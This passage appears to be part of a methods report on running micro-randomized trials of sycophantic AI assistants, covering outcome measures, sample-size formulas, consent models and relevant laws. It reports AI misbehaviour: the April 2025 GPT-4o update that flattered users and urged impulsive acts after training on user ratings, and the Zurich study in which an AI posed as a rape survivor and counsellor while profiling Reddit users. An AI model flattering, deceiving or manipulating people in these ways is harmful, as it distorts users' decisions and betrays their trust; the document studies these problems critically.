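Giving the classifier only the user's messages prevents the assistant's wording from affecting the scores directly, but people also adapt their language to the person or program they are talking to. A user may answer a warm reply with warm thanks and still feel bad afterwards. Users who leave annoyed after the assistant challenges them write no further messages to score. Researchers therefore need to check the classifier's scores against mood reports separately for each treatment, since good overall agreement could hide poor agreement after affirming replies.

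Human raters may not provide a firm standard either. To train a classifier for harmful advice, Luettgau and colleagues had professionals rate thousands of replies on a five-level scale. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 across subjects, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The classifier distinguished safe from harmful advice with 96% accuracy, but the researchers had removed the replies on which the experts differed most, and the comparison left out the middle level of harm. Experts will mostly disagree about replies that are sycophantic about a family quarrel.

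Simple counts have similar problems. The *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* measured engagement by the length of trainees' written reflections, but treated length as an imperfect proxy for depth. A user who writes 800 words about a quarrel with their sister may be thinking it through or brooding on it.

### Ratings, return visits and the GPT-4o update

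Companies already record thumbs-up ratings and return visits, so these are the easiest outcomes to measure. They are also the most likely to reward sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic chatbot's replies 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again, although it had made them less willing to repair their relationships.

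OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o suggests that relying on users' immediate ratings can contribute to sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

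Before releasing the new model, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and an A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B test covered ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. According to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

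Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The company's pre-release checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

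Two days after the update reached all users, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It has since said that the release was "the wrong call" and that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

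The A/B test probably measured whether people liked the new model, as intended. An MRT with thumbs-up ratings as its proximal outcome would have led to the same wrong conclusion with more precision. OpenAI had also trained the model to earn good ratings and then used ratings to judge it, so the test was unlikely to reveal the problem. A trial's main outcome should never be something the developer has trained the assistant to increase.

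Measuring satisfaction for longer would solve only part of this problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would catch flattery that people tire of, but not flattery they keep enjoying while their relationships suffer. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study still felt better after sycophantic conversations in the third week.

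Return visits are just as ambiguous. People may come back because the assistant is useful or because they have nobody else to talk to, and Kirk and colleagues found that how much people want to use an assistant may not match how much they like it. OpenAI and MIT researchers found that extended daily use correlated with worse outcomes for users, but this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more.

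### Outcomes for the eight-week trial

The fictional trial could combine these measures as follows.

| Measure | When | Use |
|---|---|---|
| "What is your mood right now, from 1 to 9?" | Every morning | Main outcome for wellbeing |
| "Since yesterday morning, have you tried to make up with someone?" (yes, no, or nobody to make up with) | Every morning | Main outcome for decisions |
| Whether the user drafts or sends a message to the other person through the assistant | From the draw until the next morning | Check on the survey answers |
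| Distress in the user's own messages, scored by a classifier | Every randomized conversation | Secondary outcome, if swapping the assistant's replies leaves the scores unchanged |
| Ratings and return visits | Throughout | Warning sign if they rise while attempts to make up fall |

The two main outcomes may well conflict. If affirmation raises mood by 0.2 points but makes people less likely to make up with their sister, a combined score could be near zero and suggest that affirmation does nothing. Researchers should report the two effects separately and decide before the trial how much loss on one they would accept for a given gain on the other.

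## Calculating how many users and conversations are needed

A trial's *statistical power* is the probability that it will produce a statistically significant result if the treatment has an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and a 5% significance level. With those settings, one in five trials of a treatment with an effect of that size will not produce a significant result, and one in twenty trials of a treatment with no effect will produce one. Raising the power to 90% takes about a third more participants.

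### The formula

Liao and colleagues worked out the sample size for an MRT in 2015. If the treatment has the same effect throughout the trial, their result reduces to

N = 7.85 / (T × τ × p(1 − p) × d²)

- **N** is the number of users.
- **7.85** is (1.96 + 0.84)². A result has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and a further margin of 0.84 gives an 80% chance of getting there.
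- **T** is the number of decision points per user, and **τ** is the share of them at which the user is available. Multiplied together, they give the number of randomizations per user.
- **p** is the randomization probability. The term p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5.
- **d** is the standardized effect size. Because the formula squares it, halving d quadruples the number of users.

The standard deviation used to calculate d measures how much the outcome varies across users and moments under the same treatment. In the text-message trial by Figueroa and colleagues, it was 1.92 points on a nine-point mood scale, so a d of 0.1 would be a change of about 0.2 points.

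Suppose each user has 60 conversations and is available for 80% of them, the assistant affirms with probability 0.5, and d is 0.1. The denominator is 60 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.12, and 7.85 / 0.12 is 65.4, so the trial needs 66 users. Liao and colleagues also correct for small samples, which adds about two users here, but the calculations below omit this correction.

A parallel-group trial that measured each person's mood once would need about 3,140 people to detect the same d. An MRT with 66 users can't replace that trial, though, because the trial would estimate the effect of weeks with an affirming assistant rather than the effect of one affirming conversation.

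The MRT needs fewer users because the formula gives each randomized conversation about as much weight as a person in a parallel-group trial, and 66 users with 48 available conversations each supply 3,168 such conversations. The parallel-group trial could also measure mood every morning and average each person's ratings. If stable differences between people make up half of the variance and the rest is independent from day to day, eight weeks of ratings would reduce the number of people it needs to about 1,600.

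*mHealth-Based Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention to Improve the Physical Activity Levels*, a protocol for people with spinal cord injuries, plans for both kinds of effect. It needs 82 people per group to detect a difference of 0.44 between its two groups. Within one of the groups, 69 people are enough to detect an average effect of 0.10 from single messages.

### Why correlation within a person drops out

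Forty-eight conversations with one person don't seem to be 48 independent pieces of evidence, because a gloomy user will report a low mood on most mornings, whatever the assistant did.

Because each conversation is randomized independently, the correlation between a user's mood ratings cancels out on average. To estimate the effect, the analyst in effect multiplies each rating's distance from the average by +½ after an affirming conversation and by −½ after a neutral one. Suppose a gloomy user is 2 points below average on both Tuesday and Wednesday. Each day then contributes −1 to the total if the conversation was affirming and +1 if it was neutral. Wednesday's draw is independent of Tuesday's, so the two contributions are equally likely to have the same sign or opposite signs. In a parallel-group trial, the user stays in one condition, so both contributions always have the same sign and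 the correlation doesn't cancel.

For this argument, Liao and colleagues assume that the researchers have correctly specified how the average outcome and the effect change over time, and that the outcome varies by the same amount under both treatments and throughout the trial. They also assume that the correlation between the unexplained parts of a person's outcomes at two moments does not depend on which treatments the person received at those moments.

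They then simulated trials that broke these assumptions. Correlation between successive outcomes made no consistent difference to power, and power stayed close to 80% when past treatments affected availability and later outcomes. Power fell furthest, to about 70%, when the outcome varied more at weekends and its standard deviation was 20% larger after treatment. With a chat assistant, outcomes could easily vary more after treatment if affirmation delights some users and irritates others.

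### When people respond differently

If affirmation helps some users and harms others, the correlation no longer cancels. A user who benefits more than average will score above expectation after affirming conversations and below it after neutral ones. The analysis multiplies these departures by +½ and −½ respectively, so both products are positive and add up across the user's conversations.

To see what this costs, imagine estimating the effect separately for each user. With the outcome's standard deviation set to 1, the random noise in one user's estimate has a variance of 1 / (T × τ × p(1 − p)), or 1/12 in the example. The users' true effects also differ from one another, with a variance of v. The variance of the average over N users is therefore

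[v + 1 / (T × τ × p(1 − p))] / N

and the number of users becomes

N = 7.85 × [v + 1 / (T × τ × p(1 − p))] / d²

If individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.2, v is 0.04, and the example needs 7.85 × (0.04 + 0.083) / 0.01, or 97 users instead of 66. More conversations per user shrink the second term in the brackets but do not change v. However many conversations each user has, the trial would need at least 7.85 × 0.04 / 0.01, or 32 users.

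| Conversations per user | Share available | Users needed if everyone responds alike | Users needed if effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.8 | 66 | 97 |
| 120 | 0.8 | 33 | 65 |
| 600 | 0.8 | 7 | 38 |
| No limit | 0.8 | No minimum | 32 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 524 | 555 |

A standard deviation of 0.2 is large when the average effect is 0.1. If the effects follow a bell curve, affirmation lowers mood for about three users in ten. Nobody has measured this spread for an assistant's replies, but it would be odd to assume that sycophancy affects every user equally.

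The table also assumes that everyone has the same number of conversations. If half of the users have 20 and half have 100, the average is still 60, but the heavy users' individual reactions dominate the estimate. The number of users needed then rises from 97 to 111.

Researchers can reduce the number of conversations needed by adjusting for information collected before each randomization, such as the user's mood that morning. If this information explains half of the variation in the outcome, adjusting for it improves precision as much as doubling the number of conversations. *The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017) gives an example from a study of people quitting smoking, where adjusting for the share of the past hour they had spent stressed might increase power substantially.

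### Rare moments

The last row of the table roughly matches the case of borderline refusals. If only one conversation in ten contains a request that the assistant could reasonably either grant or decline, each user supplies six randomizations and the trial needs 524 users. Comparing two of three equally likely styles of refusal would take 785 users. Differences between people hardly matter here, because the noise in six observations per person is much larger.

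With even fewer decision points, an MRT's required sample size gets closer to that of an ordinary trial. *Optimizing Engagement with Digital Mental Health Resources*, a protocol for trials on a mental health website, allows at most two randomizations per visitor, so the trials' power depends mainly on how many people visit. That is fine for a busy website or a company with millions of users, but not for a university team that has to recruit and pay each participant.

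Small errors in the assumed availability also change the required sample size considerably. For DIAMANTE, a text-message program that encourages walking, *A Flexible Micro-Randomized Trial Design and Sample Size Considerations* (2022) gives a sample size of 230 participants at 70% availability and 319 at 50%.

### Fading effects and dropout

If the effect changes during the trial, the d in the simple formula is its average over all randomized moments. Suppose the effect of an affirming conversation starts at 0.2 and falls steadily to zero over eight weeks. The average is 0.1, so the trial still needs 66 users. Stopping after four weeks would halve the number of conversations but raise the average to 0.15, so the trial would need 59 users. Continuing for another eight weeks with the effect at zero would double the number of conversations but halve the average to 0.05, so the trial would need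 131 users. A longer trial can therefore be less likely to detect the average effect, but a team that stops at four weeks won't see the effect disappear.

Researchers can also test for an effect that follows a particular curve over time. For HeartSteps, Liao and colleagues assumed that the effect would be zero on the first day and peak on day 29. With an average effect of 0.1, availability of 70% and a treatment probability of 0.4, the test needed the 32 participants mentioned earlier. A test for a constant effect would have needed about 25, because it estimates one quantity instead of three.

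Assuming the wrong trend in the effect over time can be worse than assuming no trend. In simulations from *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments* (Lin and Qian, 2025), calculations that assumed a constant effect still gave adequate sample sizes when the effect changed over time, provided that the assumed average was right. Calculations that assumed a straight-line trend sometimes gave too few participants. Lin and Qian recommend assuming a constant effect unless there is strong evidence for a specific pattern.

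Dropout raises the number of users needed less in an MRT than in a trial that measures its outcome only at the end, because people who leave an MRT halfway have already supplied half of their data. If a quarter of the users in the main example leave at the midpoint, the number needed rises from 66 to 75. Missing answers also raise it, from 66 to 79 if users complete 84% of morning surveys, as in the study by Businelle and colleagues.

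To allow for people who supply no usable data, researchers should divide the number of people needed by the share expected to remain. In the spinal cord protocol, the two-group comparison needs 82 people per group, and the recruitment target adds 20% to allow for 20% dropout, giving 98. But 80% of 98 is only 78. Dividing 82 by 0.8 gives a target of 103.

### Unequal probabilities and several versions

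In the main example, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the required sample size only from 66 to 69, but lowering p to 0.2 raises it to 103.

Lin and Qian's 2025 paper extends the calculation to treatments with several versions. For a constant difference between two versions, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, it comes to

N = 7.85 × (1/p₁ + 1/p₂) / (T × τ × d²)

where d is now the difference between the two versions. With affirming and neutral replies at 0.5 each, this gives the familiar 66. A third option, with all three equally likely, raises the need to 99 for the same comparison, and a fourth raises it to 131. If the team wants to test three comparisons and divides the 5% significance level among them, each needs about a third more users again.

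Lin and Qian's example is a trial with the same schedule and probabilities as HeartSteps, but whose participants are always available. They estimate the difference in effect between walking suggestions and suggestions to get up and move at 0.053 standard deviations. The trial would need 93 people to detect it. HeartSteps had 44, too few to show which kind of suggestion works better. When Lin and Qian reanalysed its data, the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

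Pooling versions of a treatment reduces the number of users needed. For DIAMANTE, *A Flexible Micro-Randomized Trial Design and Sample Size Considerations* calculates that 72 people would be enough to test three kinds of motivational message as a single treatment, compared with 117 to test them separately. A team studying sycophancy could likewise pool praise, agreement and reassurance, but would not know which of them had an effect.

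When treatment probabilities are unequal and a treatment changes how much the outcome varies, Lin and Qian advise adding 10–20% to the sample.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a user phones their sister, the number of users and conversations needed depends on how common the outcome is and how much the treatment changes it. Lin and Qian published a method for these outcomes in 2026 and applied it to Drink Less, an app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. Every evening for 30 days, the app sent a standard message, a new message or nothing, and the outcome was whether the user opened the app within the hour.

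Users opened the app on 3.6% of evenings without a message, about 12% of evenings with a new message (3.27 times as likely), and about 13% of evenings with a standard one (3.62 times as likely). The trial's 349 participants were more than enough to show that messages increased app opening, but it would have needed 1,197 to detect the difference between the two kinds of message with 80% power.

An assistant's effect on decisions could be about as hard to detect. In the fictional eight-week trial, each user has an average of 2.8 affirming and 2.8 neutral conversations about conflicts. Suppose users try to make up with someone on 20% of the mornings after a neutral conversation and 17% after an affirming one. A simple calculation for the difference between two proportions, which assumes that everyone responds alike, gives a required sample of 938 users. If attempts were rarer, at 4% and 3.4%,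 the trial would need about 5,550 users to detect the same relative change.

### Moderators

Many of the most interesting questions are about when an effect is larger, and answering them takes many more users. To test whether affirmation works differently at night, researchers estimate one effect from the night-time conversations and another from the rest, then subtract. If half of the conversations take place at night, each estimate has twice the variance of the overall one, and their difference has four times the variance. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between the two effects therefore takes 262 users, about four times the original 66. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 1,047. If only a tenth of the conversations take place at night, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 727.

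*Closed-loop cognitive state control*, which proposes an MRT of support timed to people's mental state, says that testing moderators usually requires a sample two to four times as large. That estimate is too low unless the difference in effect between the two kinds of moment is at least as large as the average effect. Lin and Qian list a sample size formula for moderators as future work, so for now researchers have to use simulations to calculate the sample they need.

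### Calculators

Several free tools do these calculations:

- **MRT-SS Calculator.** Seewald, Sun and Liao (2016), in *MRT-SS Calculator*, describe a web application based on the formula of Liao and colleagues. The user enters the length of the trial, the number of decision points a day, the probabilities, and constant, linear or curved patterns for availability and the effect. It returns either the sample size or the power for a given number of people. If the answer is below 10, it returns 10 with a warning.
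- **MRTSampleSize.** Liao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *MRTSampleSize*, provide the same method as a package for the statistics program R.
- **MRTSampleSizeBinary.** Wong-Toi, Dahdoul and Qian (2023), in *MRTSampleSizeBinary*, cover yes-or-no outcomes with two treatment options.
- **Several versions.** Xu, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Level Micro-Randomized Trial*, offer an R function and a web application that also allow researchers to add new versions during the trial. Lin and Qian have published R code for both of their methods.

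None of these methods includes a term for lasting differences in how people respond, so the sample sizes they give for an assistant trial are best treated as minimums.

### A procedure

Researchers should set d to the smallest effect that would change what they do, or to the low end of a plausible range. A pilot is a good source for the outcome's standard deviation, availability and the share of surveys completed, but not for d, because effects from small pilots tend to be too large, as *Closed-loop cognitive state control* warns. In *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress*, lowering d from 0.2 to 0.15 raised the recommended sample from 30 to 51. The best tip in the trial by Figueroa and colleagues had an estimated effect of about 0.03, and detecting an effect that small from an assistant's reply would require 727 users in the main example.

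If nobody can suggest a sensible d, Xu and colleagues recommend choosing the sample size for precision instead. In the main example, a 95% confidence interval of ±0.05 would require 129 users, or 190 if individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.2.

By a first calculation, the fictional eight-week trial needs 561 users to detect a d of 0.1 between affirming and neutral conversations. If a quarter of the morning answers are missing, it needs 748. Allowing the effect to vary between users with a standard deviation of 0.2 raises this to about 780. That is far more than 66 users, mainly because each user supplies ten randomized conversations instead of 48, and almost half of the ten go to the default assistant.

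To estimate power, the team writes a program that simulates trials in which users react differently and have different numbers of conversations, the effect fades, and some answers are missing. The program randomizes as the real trial would and runs the planned analysis on each simulated trial. The share of trials with a significant result is the estimated power. Liao and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials for each situation, which is enough to estimate power to within about 2.5 percentage points. The team should also run the simulation with the average effect set to zero and check that about 5% of the results are still significant. If many more are, the analysis is faulty and adding users won't fix it.

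When the budget fixes the number of users, as it often does, researchers should calculate and report the smallest effect the trial could detect. *Refocusing of Attention on Positive Events Using Monitoring-Based Feedback and Microinterventions*, a protocol for people with chronic pain, reported that its expected 35 participants would be enough to detect effects of 0.16 for its daily feedback and 0.18 for its short exercises. With 200 users, the same missing answers and the same variation between people, the eight-week trial could detect a d of about 0.2, or 0.4 points on the nine-point mood scale if its standard deviation is again 1.92. A null result would then not rule out that affirmation raises or lowers mood by 0.2 points.

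## Consent, deception and protection from harm

In the fictional eight-week trial, the assistant sometimes tells users they are right when their own account gives reason to doubt it. A user who believes such a reply may skip their sister's dinner and regret it. The researchers could prevent this by labelling the affirming replies, but users who know a reply is deliberate flattery will probably not react as they would to ordinary flattery, so the trial would no longer measure the effect of ordinary flattery.

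Repeated randomization makes informed consent and protection from harm more difficult. Participants in a parallel-group trial can learn their assistant's habits, but in an MRT the assistant's honesty or helpfulness changes at random, so one that gave sound advice on Monday may flatter the user on Tuesday. Participants also consent once, perhaps while calm, to randomizations that will take place weeks later, when some of them will be upset.

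### Five consent models

| Model | What users learn | What it protects | Bias it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Which replies are affirming, as they arrive | Users can discount each reply at once | Labels change the treatment |
| Disclosure that behaviour will vary | That the assistant will sometimes flatter them, but not when | An informed choice about the main risk | Users may look out for flattery and trust every reply less |
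| Incomplete information with debriefing | That they are in a study, with its real purpose explained at the end | The choice to take part in research, and the truth afterwards | Little suspicion, but people who object at the end may withdraw their data |
| Opt-out | That experiments are running, and how to switch them off | People who read the notice and object | The trial loses those people, who may differ from the rest |
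| Terms of service alone | Whatever they read in the contract | Very little | Almost none, unless the experiment becomes known |

Several recent chatbot studies withheld information from participants and debriefed them afterwards. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) told people that they would see AI-generated replies, but not that some contained deliberate falsehoods. *Power of Words* (2025) tested how well chatbots could draw out private information, while participants thought the study was about their general experience with chatbots. The researchers later offered to delete the data of anyone who was uncomfortable, and nobody asked them to. The lack of requests is weak evidence that participants would have agreed beforehand, because they had already revealed the information and had to speak up to object.

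A second consent form is better because everyone has to make a decision. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), participants did three cybersecurity tasks with a chatbot that gave sound advice and two with one trained to give bad advice, without knowing about the switch. Afterwards the researchers explained the deception, taught them the correct advice and asked them to sign the real consent form. Anyone who refused still got full pay, and the researchers deleted their data. In an MRT, deleting this data could bias the results if people who had received a lot of flattery were more likely to refuse.

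Another option is *authorized deception*, in which participants agree beforehand that researchers may mislead them or withhold a study's purpose. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), in which assistants had hidden incentives to steer users, described its approach this way. The researchers also excluded self-harm and other high-stakes subjects from the conversations.

Vague warnings are not disclosure. The consent form for *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) warned that information in the study might not be accurate. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) offers sample wording that warns of "inaccurate or inappropriate" answers. Both warnings would be true of any chatbot, so participants could not infer from them that researchers had made the assistant worse on purpose.

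For a sycophancy trial, the best choice is to tell participants that the assistant's behaviour will vary. The consent form could read: "In some conversations, the assistant will take your side more than the facts justify. We will tell you which ones when the study ends." Participants will probably trust the assistant less than ordinary users do, so the trial may underestimate the effect of sycophancy. The team could estimate this bias by randomizing participants between two consent texts, as long as both disclose the risk. Because people forget what they signed, the team should also repeat the disclosure every week or two.

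### When US rules allow less than full consent

The main US regulation on research with people is the Common Rule, which applies to studies that federal agencies conduct or fund. Many universities apply it to their other research too. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews the ethics of studies, may waive consent or let researchers withhold information if:

- the study involves no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of everyday life or a routine examination
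- the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver or alteration
- any use of identifiable private information is necessary in that form
- the waiver or alteration does not harm participants' rights or welfare
- participants receive further information afterwards, where appropriate

A comparison of two polite reminders to take a break might qualify for a full waiver of consent. A sycophancy trial probably wouldn't, because researchers can run one with volunteers. Kirk and colleagues obtained consent from everyone in their four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, and 91% of the 1,996 people who had at least one session stayed to the end. Not telling participants when the flattery will occur is easier to justify, since the trial could not work if they knew. The Common Rule also exempts some "benign behavioral interventions" from most requirements, but they must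 be harmless and brief, which eight weeks of occasional flattery is not, and participants must agree in advance to any deception.

These rules often don't bind companies. No federal agency funds a typical product test, and the Common Rule defines research as work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) explains that tests for a company's own use don't usually fit that definition, and mentions that Google once ran 41 experiments to find the shade of blue that drew the most clicks. A company can attract more criticism for publishing its findings than for keeping them secret. State law can be stricter. Maryland extends the federal rules to research with people in the state, regardless of who funds it.

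University researchers who work with a company must still follow their own institution's rules. In *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability*, researchers tested vaccination messages on Meta's advertising platform without seeking consent. The University of Texas at Austin's IRB approved this because the researchers saw only aggregate statistics. That reason would not apply to an assistant trial in which researchers needed to see each user's conversations and moods.

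### Three experiments that caused an outcry

For a week in January 2012, Facebook showed some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to see whether emotions spread online. According to HIIG's *All the world's a laboratory*, the experiment changed the feeds of 689,003 users without their knowledge. People who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words themselves.

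When Facebook's emotional contagion study appeared in 2014, critics objected that users had agreed only to the company's standard terms and that nobody outside it had meaningfully reviewed the ethics, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*. The journal published an expression of concern. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, report that Facebook and the lead author apologised, and that the reaction had surprised both. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni defended the study, arguing that the effect was tiny and that platforms routinely nudge people in similar ways. But a tiny average effect doesn't rule out harm to some users, and the point about nudging is as much a criticism of platforms as a defence of the experiment.

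In October 2022, Koko, a service where people give each other emotional support, let helpers use GPT-3 to draft their replies. Helpers could edit, send or reject each draft. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, the test produced 30,000 messages for about 4,000 people. Recipients rated these messages higher than those written by humans alone, but Koko ended the test after a few days because the messages "felt kind of sterile".

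In January 2023, Koko's co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that the messages stopped working when people found out that a machine had helped to write them. Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people in distress. Morris replied that "people" meant himself and his team, and that every AI-assisted message had carried a note that it was written with "Koko Bot". New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) reports that no IRB had reviewed the test, that Morris said it was exempt from informed consent, and that most users of Koko's services were adolescents. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told Gizmodo that people seeking such support are vulnerable and that anyone testing new technology on them should "overly disclose" what they are doing. If Morris's account is right, the deception was much less serious than it first appeared, but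 an outside review before the test would have left a record of what users knew.

Over several months, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. To personalize the comments, a second model inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the instructions to this model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

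The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and given the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. The CMV Mod Team (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, adds that the researchers switched from values-based to personalized arguments without consulting the committee again. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards and said they would have refused permission.

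The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university formally warned the principal investigator but at first defended publication, because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. Reddit then announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

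Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the researchers also apologised. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the study began, so responsibility lay with the researchers. A trial therefore needs a named institution that can stop it, and any major change to the treatment needs a new review.

### Do people object to the treatment or to the experiment?

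Some of the anger at such experiments may be misplaced. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, people read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent infections. The director had safety precautions printed on doctors' badges, displayed them on posters, or randomly assigned patients to the badge or the poster to see which worked better. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, participants rated the badge 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

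No version of the story mentioned consent. Across four of the studies, though, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that people had not consented or been informed, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy. Many participants also disliked experiments in a scenario where patients at a walk-in clinic already got one of two drugs depending on which doctor was free. Healthcare workers reacted much as the public did.

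Meyer and colleagues argue that if neither of two policies is objectionable or clearly better, comparing them in an experiment is no worse than imposing either one without testing it. They give the example of Pearson Education, which randomly assigned schools to maths and computer science software with or without encouraging messages and was criticized for it. Students who got no encouraging messages attempted more problems. Without the test, the company might have followed its instincts and given everyone the worse version.

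This argument applies to assistants. Companies change them for everyone without asking, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update in April 2025. Consent matters for such updates if it matters for experiments. Randomizing a change among some users first would expose fewer people to it and show more about its effects.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, reply that people object to the policies being tested, not to experimenting itself. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each objectionable to 30% of people, but an experiment that randomizes between them is objectionable to 60%. Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven of the scenarios by pairing ratings of the two policies and taking the lower one from each pair. These lower ratings averaged 3.44, compared with 3.48 for the experiments,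 so the apparent aversion disappeared.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people rated the experiment lower on average than the policy they liked less. Across all five, 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy. This is strong evidence that some people dislike experiments themselves, though 37% ranked the experiment best.

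The wording of these studies may matter a great deal. Mazar and colleagues (2023) replicated the result of one of the original studies but did not find a general aversion to experiments in six modified versions, and concluded that the effect was not robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the modified versions changed many details at once and still showed aversion on some measures. None of these studies covered AI assistants.

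The argument is much weaker when researchers expect one treatment to do harm. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that many ethicists would consider it unethical to randomize people to a treatment already known to be worse than the standard one. Cheng and colleagues found in experiments that sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair relationships, so a team can't easily claim not to know whether flattery is harmful. A company that secretly flattered all its users would also be deceiving them, even if it weren't running an experiment.

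The protections a trial needs depend on what users would otherwise receive. If the product already flatters people, assigning some conversations to a neutral assistant reduces their exposure, and few people could object. Making the assistant more sycophantic than the product adds a risk, so it needs explicit consent and a limit on users' exposure. Comparing two harmless break reminders is the kind of test Meyer and colleagues have in mind, and a notice with an opt-out would be enough.

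### Which laws apply

No single law governs these trials.

| Law | Trials it covers | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Academic or commercial trials of AI systems on the EU market or in use there, apart from the research exclusion below | No purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm |
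| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Trials of systems that interact directly with people in the EU, with the same exclusion | People must know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious |
| EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Real-world tests, before release and outside an official sandbox, of listed high-risk systems such as hiring tools | An approved test plan, documented informed consent and the right to leave at any time |
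| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Trials that process personal data, if the organisation is established in the EU, or offers services to people there or monitors them | A legal basis for using the data, with stricter conditions for health, religion, politics and sex life |
| New York's AI companion law | Trials in New York of systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship, with memory, unprompted emotional questions and continuing personal dialogue | A protocol for suicidal users, and notices that the companion is not human, repeated at least every three hours in long sessions |
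| California's SB 243 | Trials in California of chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship; customer-service bots are exempt | A protocol for suicidal users, a notice if people could mistake the bot for a human, and break reminders every three hours for users known to be minors |

The AI Act's consent rule does not cover a typical sycophancy trial, because general chat assistants are not on the list of high-risk systems. Article 5 could cover such a trial, but only if every part of its definition applied, including significant harm. Flattery could cause that harm if it led someone to stop taking insulin, but is unlikely to if it led them to skip a dinner. The article has no general exception for people who consent. The Act excludes systems that researchers develop and use solely for science, so a university's own research chatbot may fall outside it. A separate exclusion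 for research before a product's release does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

The GDPR is likely to apply to far more trials. A team may conceal which replies are affirming, but if it relies on consent to process people's data, it still has to explain what it collects, why, and how long it will keep it. Conversations about family quarrels will often reveal someone's health or beliefs. The team needs explicit consent to process that information, or another specific basis such as a research provision in EU or national law. In the Zurich case, the cantonal data protection commissioner was concerned about the apparent profiling of users, which is a separate problem from the fake identities.

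Neither the New York law nor the California law requires consent to randomization, but both set minimum protections that every treatment must include. A trial in New York can't randomly withhold the three-hour notice from users of an AI companion, and a trial in California can't withhold break reminders from users it knows to be minors. California defines companion chatbots by what they can do, so its law may cover some general assistants that New York's does not. A university that runs its own companion chatbot could count as an operator under either law. A separate Illinois law restricts the use of AI to provide therapy, so a team should not advertise a research assistant there as a therapist.

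### Safeguards for the eight-week trial

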